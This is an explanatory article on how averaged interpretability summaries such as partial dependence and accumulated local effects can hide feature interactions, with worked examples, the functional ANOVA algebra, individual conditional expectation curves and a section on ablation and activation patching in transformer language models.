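# How averaged summaries of neural networks can hide interactions between features

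## Averaged effects, individual effects and interactions

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, and reading those parameters does not reveal how the network turns input numbers into a prediction. Researchers therefore describe networks through summaries, many of which are averages. A researcher changes one input, or one part inside the network, records how much the output rises or falls, repeats this for many cases and reports the mean. An input with a mean effect of zero can still matter in every case, because its effect may depend on the value of another input, raising the output in some cases and lowering it in others.

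A standard example uses data from the Capital Bikeshare scheme in Washington, D.C., which cover rentals, weather and the calendar for 17,379 hours in 2011 and 2012. In *Effector*, Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to predict hourly rentals from eleven inputs, including the hour of the day and whether it was a working day. The network predicts two peaks at commuting times on working days and a single peak on weekends and holidays, when people ride for leisure.

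Averaging over all days blends the two patterns. In scikit-learn's *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation Plots*, a tutorial that fits a smaller network to data from the same scheme, the averaged curve for the hour peaks at about 7 am and 6 pm. This curve hides the fact that rentals don't follow the commute on weekends, and it understates the peaks on working days. Using a different type of model, Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) found in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* that the hour had opposite effects on the two kinds of day. Around noon and in the afternoon, predictions dipped for working days but were at their highest for other days. Gkolemis and colleagues found that the averaged curve for the hour typically moves the prediction by 122 rentals, while the curves for individual cases typically differ from that average by 96.

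The working-day input is a more direct answer to the opening question. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, fitted a model made of many small decision trees to the bike data. They separated each input's main effect, the part left after averaging over all other inputs, from the effects it has only in combination with others. Working day had no main effect but a strong effect in combination with the hour. On working days, the model predicted more rentals in the morning and fewer at night and around noon. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) reports a similar result for a neural network with 35 hidden units. Working day ranked fifth of ten inputs by main effect, with a score of 0.090. When the score included combinations, it rose to 0.561, and working day ranked second, behind the hour.

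### Partial dependence and individual curves

We can write the model as a function f that returns one number, the prediction f(x, c), where x is the feature under study and c is all the other features together. A feature here is one input variable, such as a column in a table of data or, for a language model, a word or sentence of the prompt. Researchers who study the inside of networks often use "feature" differently, for a quantity that the network computes internally.

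Partial dependence (PD), which the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, is the model's mean output when an analyst sets x to a chosen value v and leaves the other features as they are in the data:

PD(v) = E[ f(v, C) ]

Here C is a random draw of the other features from the background distribution, meaning the set of cases over which the analyst averages, and E is the mean over such draws. With n cases in hand, whose other features are c₁ to cₙ, the estimate is

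PD(v) ≈ (1/n) × [ f(v, c₁) + f(v, c₂) + … + f(v, cₙ) ]

To compute a PD curve, the analyst sets one column of the table to a value v in every row, runs the model on all the rows, and averages the predictions. The analyst repeats this for each value of v and plots the averages against v.

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed keeping a separate curve for each row. The individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve for row i is f(v, cᵢ) as v varies, with the row's other features cᵢ held fixed. The PD curve is the pointwise mean of the ICE curves, so it is not enough to recover them.

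An invented model with two features shows how much averaging can hide. The features are the hour, either 8 am or 1 pm, and the type of day, either a working day or a day off, so the model makes only four predictions.

| Predicted rentals | 8 am | 1 pm | Change from 8 am to 1 pm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working day (ICE curve) | 400 | 200 | −200 |
| Day off (ICE curve) | 200 | 400 | +200 |
| Mean of the two (PD curve) | 300 | 300 | 0 |

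Each of the first two rows is an ICE curve for the hour. Their mean is (400 + 200) / 2 = 300 at 8 am and (200 + 400) / 2 = 300 at 1 pm, so the PD curve is flat, even though the hour shifts the prediction by 200 rentals on every day. The columns show that a working day adds 200 rentals at 8 am and removes 200 at 1 pm, so its mean effect is also zero. Both features therefore have flat PD curves, although together they determine the whole output.

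The flat line depends on the background distribution as well as the model. The table gives both kinds of day equal weight. If five days in seven are working days, the mean becomes (5 × 400 + 2 × 200) / 7, or about 343, at 8 am, and about 257 at 1 pm. The same model's PD curve then falls by 86 rentals, which is less than half the fall on a working day, while rentals on a day off rise. The real bike data are closer to this second case. Most days are working days, so the averaged curve shows a weaker version of their pattern and hides the pattern for days off. Exact cancellation needs a balance that real data seldom have, and the next section works out the algebra.

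Trained networks reproduce the balanced case when the data contain it. Herbinger and colleagues simulated 500 cases in which the outcome rose with one feature at a slope of 3 when another feature was positive, and fell at the same slope otherwise. A network with ten hidden units accounted for 94% of the variation in new data. Its PD curve for the first feature was nearly horizontal, while the ICE curves varied widely around it.

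### Additivity and interaction

A model is additive in x if it splits into two parts, one that depends only on x and one that depends only on the other features:

f(x, c) = g(x) + h(c)

Changing x from a to b then changes the output by g(b) − g(a), which does not depend on c, so the effect is the same for every case. Goldstein and colleagues point out that the ICE curves of such a model all have the same shape and differ only in height. The PD curve has that shape too, so averaging loses no information about the feature's effect.

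An interaction occurs when the effect of x depends on the value of another feature, so the model cannot be split this way. In the invented table, the change from 8 am to 1 pm is −200 on one kind of day and +200 on the other, and no choice of g and h can produce both. The PD curve alone doesn't show whether a model is additive, since a flat or smoothly rising line may be the mean of identical curves or of very different ones.

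Much of what a model learns can consist of interactions between features. The scikit-learn tutorial fits a second model to the bike data, built from decision trees, and then refits it with all interactions forbidden. The refitted model explains 38% of the variation in the following year's rentals, down from 62%. Gkolemis and colleagues instead added up one averaged curve per feature and found that the sum reproduces 70.3% of the variance in their network's predictions.

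Whether an interaction exists also depends on the scale of the output. Suppose rain halves the number of rentals at every hour. Rain then removes more rentals at busy hours than at quiet ones, so rain and hour interact. On a logarithmic scale, their effects are additive, because halving always subtracts the same amount.

### Why researchers average

The first reason is that a person can read one average curve per feature, whereas the bike data yield 17,379 ICE curves for the hour alone. The scikit-learn user guide, *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*, warns that too many lines make it hard to tell cases apart. It recommends drawing the average alongside them because the individual lines do not show it clearly.

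The mean is also useful for decisions about a whole population. The textbook chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* describes PD as the average prediction if every case were forced to take the given value. Someone who has to choose one value for everyone, such as a single price or dose, may need exactly that number, because the predicted total for the population is the mean times the number of cases, however much the individual curves differ. But the curve describes cause and effect only inside the model, where the analyst changes the feature and observes the prediction, and the world may work differently.

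When features are correlated, setting one of them to the same value in every case creates unrealistic cases. The same chapter gives the example of height and weight, where setting everyone's height to 2 metres creates people of that height who weigh less than 50 kg. In the bike data, setting "working day" to yes in every row creates Sundays that are working days. The model's predictions for these rows enter the average, although nothing in the training data constrained them. To avoid this, *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* averages the effects of small changes to a feature, using only cases whose values are already nearby. ICE curves have the same problem, since they include the same unrealistic cases.

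### The parts of a language model

Researchers who study large language models use the same kind of average, but they often change a part of the network instead of an input. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a score for every token that could come next. Almost all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017.

A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. A typical layer contains two kinds of component, attention heads and feed-forward layers (also called MLPs). An attention head moves information between positions by computing, for each token, a weighted mix of information from the current and earlier tokens. An MLP applies a nonlinear function to each position separately. Each component computes an output from the current vector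 and adds it to that vector. At any depth, the vector at each position is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the components so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls this view central to the field because it lets researchers divide a model's computation into contributions from single components.

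The addition does not make a transformer additive in the sense defined above, because a later component takes the whole sum as its input, so what it adds can depend on what any earlier component added. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists the steps the simple picture leaves out, including layer normalisation, which rescales the vector, and the nonlinear functions inside attention heads and feed-forward layers. All of these steps let components interact, much as the hour and the working day do.

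Researchers can measure what a component contributes by ablating it, which means replacing its output during a run and comparing the final scores with those of an unmodified run. The replacement can be zero, the component's mean output over a reference set of prompts, or its output on another prompt. Each choice compares the component with a different baseline, and using the mean makes an average part of the intervention itself.

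Activation patching copies a component's output from one run of a model into another. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes it in three steps. The researcher first runs the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and stores every component's output. The second run uses a changed prompt that lacks the relevant information, such as one that names the Colosseum. In the third run, the researcher uses one of these prompts but replaces a single component's output with its output from the other, then lets the rest of the computation proceed. If putting the clean output into the Colosseum run raises the score of "Paris", that component carries information that helps restore the original answer. Putting the Colosseum output into the clean run tests whether the original answer needs the component.

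Intervening this way on one prompt gives an individual effect, comparable to the difference between two points on an ICE curve. Researchers commonly repeat the intervention over many prompts and report the mean effect, so the prompts serve as the background distribution.

Interventions of this kind are also the usual way to find circuits. Researchers draw the model as a graph whose nodes are usually attention heads and feed-forward layers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that two nodes are connected if the output of one can contribute to the input of the other, and that connections can skip layers because every output stays in the running sum. A circuit is a small part of this graph that recovers most of the full model's performance on a particular task, such as copying a token from earlier in the text. Makou and colleagues stress that the circuit found depends on how the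 researcher draws the graph, selects the connections and measures performance.

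## How averaging makes an effect disappear

In the invented bike model, the hour and the type of day each have a flat PD curve, yet together they determine every prediction. We can find their effects by splitting the model into a constant, a main effect for each feature and terms for the interactions. Statisticians call this the functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) decomposition. According to *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026), Hoeffding introduced it in 1948 for independent variables, and Stone and Hooker later extended it to dependent ones.

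### Splitting a model into separate effects

For a model with three features, the decomposition is

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = g₀ + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + g₃(x₃) + g₁₂(x₁, x₂) + g₁₃(x₁, x₃) + g₂₃(x₂, x₃) + g₁₂₃(x₁, x₂, x₃)

The constant g₀ is the mean output. The terms with one feature are main effects, those with two features are two-way interactions, and g₁₂₃ is what remains after subtracting the other terms from the output. More features add more terms in the same way.

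The equation alone does not settle what the terms are, because we could put the whole model into g₁₂₃ and set everything else to zero. Herbinger and colleagues give the condition that makes the terms unique when the features are independent. Every term except the constant must average to zero over any one of its features, whatever values its other features take. For the two-way term g₁₂, this means

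E[ g₁₂(X₁, x₂) ] = 0 for every x₂, and E[ g₁₂(x₁, X₂) ] = 0 for every x₁

where a capital letter marks a feature that varies over the background distribution. It follows that any two different terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the model's output.

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, give a recipe for computing the terms. For any set of features, we average the model over all the features outside the set and then subtract the terms for every smaller set:

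g₀ = E[ f(X₁, X₂, X₃) ]

g₁(x₁) = E[ f(x₁, X₂, X₃) ] − g₀

g₁₂(x₁, x₂) = E[ f(x₁, x₂, X₃) ] − g₁(x₁) − g₂(x₂) − g₀

In the invented bike model, the constant is 300 rentals and both main effects are zero, so all the variation in the predictions comes from the interaction term. That term is +100 for working days at 8 am and days off at 1 pm, and −100 for the other two combinations.

### What the PD curve keeps

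To get the PD curve for x₁ at a value v, we can average the decomposition term by term:

1. The constant g₀ and the main effect g₁(v) contain no other feature, so averaging leaves them as they are.
2. The terms g₂, g₃ and g₂₃ contain only other features, and they average to zero.
3. The terms g₁₂, g₁₃ and g₁₂₃ contain x₁ and at least one other feature. Averaging over that other feature gives zero, whatever the value of v.

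This leaves

PD(v) = g₀ + g₁(v)

According to *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (Liu and Hiabu, 2026), a feature's partial dependence (PD) curve carries no information about any interaction that involves the feature. A flat PD curve therefore shows only that the feature's main effect is zero.

Plotting PD for two features at once shows their interaction, because the average keeps g₁₂ along with g₀, g₁ and g₂. It still removes every interaction with a third feature. For example, if a model multiplies three features that are each equally likely to be −1 or 1, all the two-feature plots are flat as well. The number of plots also grows quickly with the number of inputs, and the bike network's eleven inputs form 55 pairs.

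### Where the lost terms go

The interaction terms that drop out of the mean reappear in the spread of the ICE curves. Take the ICE curve of a case whose other features are c₂ and c₃, and subtract the curve's own mean over x₁. The terms without x₁ have the same value all along the curve, so the subtraction removes them. The terms with x₁ average to zero over x₁, so the subtraction doesn't change them. The centred curve is

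g₁(v) + g₁₂(v, c₂) + g₁₃(v, c₃) + g₁₂₃(v, c₂, c₃)

The mean of the centred curves over all cases is g₁(v), so a curve can differ from that mean only through its interaction terms. Herbinger and colleagues prove this for any number of features. With independent features we can go one step further. Any two of the interaction terms differ in at least one feature other than x₁, and averaging over that feature makes one of the two zero. They are therefore uncorrelated across cases at each v, and their variances add:

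Variance of the centred curves at v = Var[ g₁₂(v, X₂) ] + Var[ g₁₃(v, X₃) ] + Var[ g₁₂₃(v, X₂, X₃) ]

In an example from the same paper, the model is f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂, and all three features are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The centred ICE curve for x₁ is v + v·x₂, a straight line with slope 1 + x₂. The slopes range from 0 to 2, with a mean of 1. Since x₂ has variance 1/3, the variance of the curves at v is v²/3. The standard deviation is 0.58 at either end of the range and zero at v = 0, where all the centred curves cross. An analyst who checked the spread only at v = 0 would conclude that x₁ does not interact with any other feature.

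An analyst can measure the spread without running the model again, because computing a partial dependence (PD) curve already produces every value on the individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. The information is lost only when the analyst reports the mean and discards the individual values.

*Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) describes a version of the decomposition that also applies to correlated features. It is built from the same kind of average as PD and matches functional ANOVA when the features are independent. In this version, PD still equals the constant plus the main effect, but the interaction terms may be correlated with one another, so the spread of the curves is no longer a simple sum of variances.

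### A simulation with opposite slopes

Goldstein and colleagues constructed a case in which nearly the whole effect sits in an interaction. They generated data from the formula

Y = 0.2 X₁ − 5 X₂ + 10 X₂ · [X₃ ≥ 0] + noise

The bracket equals 1 when X₃ is at least 0 and equals 0 otherwise. The three features are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The slope in X₂ is −5 when X₃ is negative and −5 + 10 = +5 otherwise. Raising X₂ from −1 to 1 therefore lowers the expected outcome by 10 in about half of cases and raises it by 10 in the rest.

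A boosted-tree model, which adds up many small decision trees, was fitted to a sample of 1,000 cases. The partial dependence (PD) curve for X₂ was flat, suggesting no meaningful relationship with the prediction. But the individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves rose for some cases and fell for others, in roughly straight lines.

If a share q of the cases has X₃ ≥ 0, the mean slope in the formula is −5 + 10q. In a random sample of 1,000 cases, q typically differs from one half by about 0.016, so the mean slope is typically within about 0.16 of zero. A slope that small is hard to see on a plot whose individual lines have slopes of −5 or 5.

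The decomposition also shows that PD curves would rank these features badly. X₂ and X₃ have no main effect. The main effect of X₁ is 0.2 X₁, which moves the outcome by 0.4 across its whole range. Excluding noise, X₁ contributes 0.04/3, or about 0.013, to the variance, while the interaction of X₂ and X₃ contributes 25/3, or about 8.3. An analyst who ranked the features by their PD curves would put X₁ first, although it accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation.

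### Cancellation, dilution and composition

The simulation is an example of cancellation, where positive and negative individual effects average to nearly zero. The simplest model that shows cancellation is f = x₁x₂, where each feature is either −1 or 1. Moving x₁ from −1 to 1 changes the output by +2 when x₂ is 1 and by −2 when x₂ is −1. If the two values of x₂ are equally common, the mean effect is 0, even though every individual effect has size 2.

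Cancellation can also leave a small main effect behind, which is easy to mistake for the feature's whole effect. Dassen's *PDP and Causal Interpretation* describes data in which Y = X₁² − 15 X₁X₂ plus a little noise, with both features uniform between −1 and 1. The PD curve of this formula is X₁² plus a constant, so it varies by only 1, while the ICE curves can rise or fall by up to 30. On the PD plot of a random forest trained on 1,000 such cases, X₁ appeared to have virtually no impact.

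Averaging can hide an effect by diluting it, even if the effect never changes sign. Suppose a feature changes the output by 10 in one case in 1,000 and has no effect in the others. Its mean effect is 10/1,000 = 0.01, the same as if it changed the output by 0.01 in every case. *Causal quartets* (2023) illustrates this ambiguity with four scenarios that all have a mean effect of 0.1. The effect is constant in one, varies a little in another, varies a lot in a third, and is occasionally large in a fourth.

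A common remedy for cancellation is to average the absolute values of the effects. For f = x₁x₂ this gives 2, the correct size. This doesn't help with dilution, where the mean size is still 0.01. Plotting individual curves may not help either, because a random sample of 100 cases has a 90% chance of including none of the affected ones. Someone who suspects a rare effect has to look for the conditions that produce it, or examine the largest individual effects in a much bigger sample.

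Composition effects arise when someone compares two averages that mix different kinds of cases. Suppose that adding the word "please" to a prompt raises some score by 4 points if the prompt is a question and by 1 point if it is a statement. Two researchers measure the mean effect on two collections of prompts:

| | Effect on questions | Effect on statements | Share of questions | Mean effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
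| Collection A | 4 | 1 | 90% | 3.7 |
| Collection B | 4 | 1 | 10% | 1.3 |

The word appears to matter almost three times as much in collection A, although its effect on each type of prompt is the same in both collections. Averaging can even reverse the order of the collections. If the effects in collection B were 5 and 2, larger than in A for both types, B's mean would be 2.3, still below A's 3.7. Comparing the collections within each type of prompt removes the problem, provided the researcher knows which types matter. *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization* (2026) reports an example from real language models, in which a small positive layer effect pooled over all tokens came from whitespace tokens alone.

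A change in the mix of cases can distort a comparison even when the model has no interaction in the feature under study. The example in *GRANITE* includes a feature x₃, equally often −1 or 1, that adds x₃ to the output, and a feature x₄ that adds 2x₄. The two are correlated because x₄ varies around the value of x₃ with a standard deviation of 1. The PD curve correctly shows that moving x₄ from −1 to 1 raises the output by 4. However, the mean output of actual cases with x₄ near 1 is about 5.5 higher than that of cases with x₄ near −1. The extra 1.5 comes from x₃, which equals 1 in about 88% of the cases with x₄ near 1 and 12% of those with x₄ near −1. PD avoids this error because it uses the same background cases at every value of the feature.

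### The same model with a different background

Using one background throughout still leaves the question of which one to use. In f = x₁x₂, let x₂ equal 1 in 90% of the cases instead of half. The mean effect of moving x₁ from −1 to 1 becomes

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.6

The model and its response to each kind of case are the same, and only the weights in the average have changed. The table extends the calculation to other shares, where x₁ is −1 and 1 equally often.

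| Cases with x₂ = 1 | Mean effect of moving x₁ from −1 to 1 | Variance from the main effect of x₁ | Variance from the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.6 | 64% | 36% |
| 50% | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 75% | 1.0 | 25% | 75% |
| 90% | 1.6 | 64% | 36% |
| 100% | 2.0 | 100% | 0% |

Depending on the background, an analyst could report that x₁ raises the output, lowers it or has no average effect. The background also changes how the decomposition divides effects between main effects and interactions. If x₂ equals 1 in every background case, the decomposition shows no interaction, because x₂ never varies. A feature's main effect therefore depends on both the model and the background.

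If a feature does not interact with any other, its partial dependence (PD) curve has the same shape whichever background dataset is used for averaging. A change in shape between two backgrounds therefore proves that there is an interaction. An unchanged shape does not rule one out, because both backgrounds may contain the relevant cases in the same proportions.

Many different sets of individual curves have the same mean, so a developer can deliberately make an averaged curve look harmless. *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence* (Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu, 2026) describes a way to train networks towards averaged curves of a chosen shape, though the aim there is to build in correct knowledge of the problem.

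### When the mean is enough

Averaging loses no information about a feature's effect when the model is additive in that feature, because every interaction term involving it is zero. In *Predictive Learning via Rule Ensembles*, Friedman and Popescu (2008) write such a model as the exact sum of the feature's partial dependence (PD) curve and the PD function of all the other features together, with every function centred on zero. If no features interact, the whole model is the sum of one PD curve per feature.

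Some interactions still leave a useful average. Claes and colleagues and Liu and Hiabu both show that if the model is a product, f(x, c) = g(x) · h(c), the PD curve is g(v) multiplied by a constant, the mean of h over the background. For example, if rain halves rentals at every hour, it also halves the mean, whether the background consists of busy hours or quiet ones. The curve keeps its shape as long as the constant is not zero. In f = x₁x₂ with a balanced x₂, the constant is zero, so the curve is flat. This kind of loss therefore requires an interaction, but not every interaction causes it. When a feature strengthens or weakens another's effect without reversing it, the average has the right direction and its error is mainly in size.

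The mean is a sound guide to decisions about a whole population even when the curve is flat. In the balanced model f = x₁x₂, choosing a single value of x₁ for everyone makes no difference, because the mean output is 0 for both values. But the flat curve is the wrong guide for someone who can choose x₁ case by case, because setting x₁ equal to x₂ always gives an output of 1.

Goldstein and colleagues fitted a model to 156 patients in a depression trial who had received either cognitive therapy or the antidepressant paroxetine. The PD curve for treatment was flat, but for individual patients the predicted effect of having paroxetine instead of therapy ranged from −3 to +3 points on a standard scale of depression symptoms, which the researchers consider highly significant clinically. The model generally favoured therapy for married patients and paroxetine for unmarried ones. A doctor treating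 one patient would want the individual prediction, but should treat it with caution, because the model explained only about 40% of the variation even in the data used to fit it.

A PD curve shows the result of changing the real population only under further assumptions. Dassen explains that the PD formula matches the formula for such an intervention only if no other input is a consequence of the feature and the other inputs account for any common causes of the feature and the outcome. The model must also be accurate. In one of Dassen's simulations, a feature X affected the outcome only by changing a second input, Z. Raising X raised the outcome, but the PD curves understated this effect and sloped downwards in four of nine settings. PD varies X while leaving Z at its recorded values, so it misses the effect X has through Z, even though there is no interaction between features.

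Many statisticians are wary of the population defence. Under the long-standing principle of marginality, analysts should not interpret a feature's main effect when that feature interacts with others, because the result depends on how often each combination occurs in the study. Whether this objection holds depends on where the background came from. The recorded hours of a bike scheme are a population its operator cares about, so a mean over them is useful in practice. But researchers who study language models often write or select the prompts themselves. Unless the mix matches the model's actual use, a mean effect of zero may reflect only the balance of prompts they chose.

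## What individual curves show and what they miss

A PD curve can be flat because no case responds to the feature, or because the responses cancel. Plotting a curve for each case usually shows which is true. Before the name ICE existed, Plate, Bert and colleagues demonstrated a similar plot in *Visualizing the Function Computed by a Feedforward Neural Network* (2000), on a network that predicted how smoking and drinking affect the risk of lung cancer. Goldstein and colleagues call this the closest earlier work to their own, but point out that it covered only neural networks and had no readily available software.

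### Three versions of the plot

An ICE plot shows each case's curve f(v, cᵢ) as a separate line. Goldstein and colleagues also put a dot on each line at the case's actual value. All the other points on the line are predictions for cases the analyst made up.

The lines often lie at very different heights, which makes their shapes hard to compare. A centred ICE plot removes these differences by subtracting each curve's value at a reference point v*:

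centred ICEᵢ(v) = f(v, cᵢ) − f(v*, cᵢ)

Goldstein and colleagues recommend the lowest or highest observed value as v*. The height of a line at v is then the change in that case's prediction from v* to v. The algebra in the previous section subtracted each curve's own mean instead, which shifts each line up or down without changing its shape. All the lines meet at v* by construction, so their closeness near that point is not evidence that the model is additive.

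A derivative ICE plot shows the slope of each curve:

derivative ICEᵢ(v) = ∂f(v, cᵢ) / ∂v

Goldstein and colleagues smooth each curve and estimate its slope numerically. Underneath, they plot the standard deviation of the slopes at each value of v. This standard deviation is largest where the interactions are strongest.

For an additive model f(x, c) = g(x) + h(c), the ICE curves are parallel. Every centred curve equals g(v) − g(v*) and every derivative curve equals g′(v), so the curves in each of these plots coincide. If the curves in either plot diverge or cross, the feature interacts with at least one other. A feature that raises every prediction, but by different amounts, also interacts, even if its curves never cross.

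ICE curves can also show that a model has learned little interaction between features. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases from Y = X₁² + X₂ plus noise and fitted a model that could include an interaction between the two features. The ICE curves for X₁ were nearly parallel parabolas, so the model had learned almost no interaction.

### The age of homes in Boston

The best-known example from the same paper uses Boston housing data. Goldstein and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the median home price in each census tract. One feature, which they describe as the average age of the tract's homes, had a nearly flat PD curve, with perhaps a slight decline. An analyst who saw only this curve would probably have left age out of the discussion.

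The centred ICE curves rose for some tracts and fell for others. At the oldest ages, they differed by up to about 14% of the range of prices in the data. The derivative plot showed slopes close to zero for every tract below an age of about 60. Above that age, some slopes were positive and others negative.

To find out what separated the two groups, the researchers coloured each line by whether the tract's homes had more rooms than the median. Predicted prices generally rose with age where homes had many rooms and fell where they had few. This is a modest case of cancellation in a model trained on real data, because the 14% describes the most extreme curves and the typical effect of age was smaller.

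### Missing partners and missing cases

To link the pattern in the Boston plot to the number of rooms, the researchers had to choose that feature themselves, colour the lines by it and check whether the colours separated them. A feature correlated with the number of rooms might have separated them just as well. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) note in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* that ICE curves reveal an interaction without identifying the other feature, and suggest plotting PD for two features at once. Later methods group the curves automatically.

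A plot with hundreds of lines is unreadable, so analysts usually plot only a sample of them. Goldstein and colleagues plotted a fraction of their 1,000 simulated cases and a fraction of a set of 5,000 wines.

Sampling makes diluted effects easy to miss. If, as in the earlier example, a feature matters in only 1 case in 1,000, the chance that even a random sample of 500 curves contains no such case is

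0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

So about 61% of such plots would not show the effect. An analyst needs about 3,000 curves for a 95% chance of including at least one affected case, and would then have to notice a single line among 3,000.

Drawing only the curves that differ most from the mean helps if the model is accurate, but a model's errors also tend to appear in the most unusual curves.

### Curves that follow noise

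A flexible model fits some of the random noise in its training data, which can make ICE curves differ even if the real process has no interaction. These differences will still affect the model's future predictions, so someone who wants to know how the model will behave can take them at face value. But anyone using the model to learn about housing or medicine needs to know whether the interaction is in the data.

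Goldstein and colleagues propose a visual test for the second purpose:

1. Fit a model that is additive in the feature under study, and record its errors.
2. Create new outcomes by adding reshuffled errors to the additive model's predictions. These data contain no interaction with the feature.
3. Train the original type of model on the new outcomes and draw its ICE plot.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until there are 19 such plots, and hide the real plot among them.
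5. Ask someone to pick out the plot that looks different.

If there were no interaction, a viewer would have a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot, which matches the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. In the depression trial described earlier, the real plot for treatment was clearly identifiable. This supports the idea that therapy and medication suited different patients, but it doesn't show which patients should get which treatment.

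The result was weaker for a neural network with three hidden units that predicted the quality scores of white wines. On average, its predicted score rose with pH. The individual curves mostly rose for wines with high alcohol content and fell for many with low alcohol content, and the scores varied by roughly 40% of the range in the data. Yet the researchers judged that a viewer could easily confuse the real plot with one of the 19 others, and found only modest evidence of an interaction. A large spread on an ICE plot is therefore weak evidence about the world unless the analyst knows how much spread the same training method produces from noise.

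The average is also noisy. Molnar and colleagues trained a random forest on 100 cases in which one feature had no effect on the outcome. That feature's PD curve still showed some apparent effect, and the curve changed when they retrained the forest on newly drawn data. They recommend comparing several fitted models when the aim is to learn about the data.

### Predictions for cases that do not exist

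In the wine example, the curves for low-alcohol wines turn upwards at high pH, but the data contain no low-alcohol wines with high pH. Goldstein and colleagues attribute the rise to extrapolation, meaning that the network extended a pattern from high-alcohol wines into a region where it had no data. The dots on an ICE plot mark the observed cases, so a stretch of curves without dots can reveal extrapolation.

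Extrapolation is common when features are correlated, as in the earlier example of height and weight. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley and Zhu, 2016) illustrates this with 200 cases in which two features are almost equal. To compute PD where the first feature is 0.3, the analyst combines 0.3 with every recorded value of the second feature. Nearly all of these combinations are far from any real case.

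Extrapolation can also produce a flat average when the true effect has the same direction almost everywhere. Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, simulated 2,000 cases from

Y = 200 + x₁ − 0.5 x₂ + 0.1 x₁x₂ + noise

The slope in x₂ is −0.5 + 0.1 x₁. Since x₁ has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, the slope averages 0.5 and is positive in about 99% of cases. The two features had a correlation of −0.9. One random forest explained 95.3% of the variation in the training data, but its PD curve for x₂ was almost flat. Each ICE curve rose only in a short stretch around that case's actual x₂ value and fell elsewhere. At any value of x₂, most curves were falling, so the declines cancelled the increases when averaged.

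Individual curves also mislead here. The falling curves are mostly predictions about cases that never occur, but an analyst might think they show a group of cases in which the feature has a negative effect. The curves still describe the model correctly, and as Molnar and colleagues point out, extrapolation can be the right choice for someone who wants to know how a model responds to inputs outside its usual data.

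### Accumulated local effects

Apley and Zhu proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) to avoid most of this extrapolation. The calculation moves each case only a short distance from its real value:

1. Divide the range of the feature into K intervals, with boundaries z₀, z₁, …, z_K.
2. For each case in interval k, compute the model's output with the feature at the upper boundary and at the lower one, leaving the other features alone.
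3. Average the differences f(z_k, cᵢ) − f(z_{k−1}, cᵢ) over the cases in the interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right, and shift the resulting curve so that its mean is zero.

ALE has to average differences because averaging the outputs of the cases in each interval would include the effects of any correlated features, which is the composition effect described in the previous section. ALE compares each case with itself, so anything that depends only on the other features cancels out. For an additive model, ALE and PD both recover the feature's true effect. ALE also takes less computation, because it needs only two predictions per case, while PD needs one for every point on the curve.

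In Grömping's forest, the ALE curve rose at roughly the correct rate in the middle of the range, where the data were dense, and declined slightly near the edges.

But ALE is still an average, and it can cancel in the same way as PD. Take f = x₁x₂, where x₁ varies between −1 and 1 and x₂ is −1 or 1 with equal probability, independently of x₁. Moving x₁ across an interval from 0.2 to 0.3 changes the output by +0.1 in cases with x₂ = 1 and by −0.1 in cases with x₂ = −1. The mean change is

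0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × (−0.1) = 0

The same holds for every other interval, so the accumulated curve is a flat line at zero.

When features are correlated and interact, ALE and PD produce different curves even for a perfectly fitted model. In Grömping's formula, the PD curve for x₂ has a slope of 0.5 everywhere. The ALE curve has a slope of 0.86 at x₂ = 40, 0.5 at x₂ = 50 and 0.14 at x₂ = 60. It bends because cases with a low x₂ tend to have a high x₁, which makes their slopes steeper. Grömping considers this a conceptual flaw, since part of the interaction enters what should be a main effect. Apley and Zhu defend it, arguing that nobody should expect the main effect to exclude an interaction with a correlated feature.

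PD and ALE curves are both correct, but they measure different things. PD uses the same background cases at every value of the feature, even when this creates unrealistic combinations. ALE uses realistic cases, but the mix of cases changes along the curve. A bend in an ALE curve can therefore reflect a change in the mix, even if the response is linear for every case.

### Adding a measure of spread

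Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues (2023), in *RHALE*, extended ALE to report how much the individual effects vary. The method computes the slope of the model's output at each real case. In every interval, it then reports the mean slope mₖ and the standard deviation sₖ, where

sₖ² = (1 / (nₖ − 1)) × Σ (slopeᵢ − mₖ)²

and nₖ is the number of cases in the interval. In the balanced model f = x₁x₂, the slopes in x₁ are 1 and −1, so the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is about 1. In the simulation with opposite slopes from the previous section, the ordinary ALE curve for X₂ was flat. RHALE gave a mean slope near 0 with a standard deviation near 5, and its plot of the individual slopes showed two clusters, at −5 and 5.

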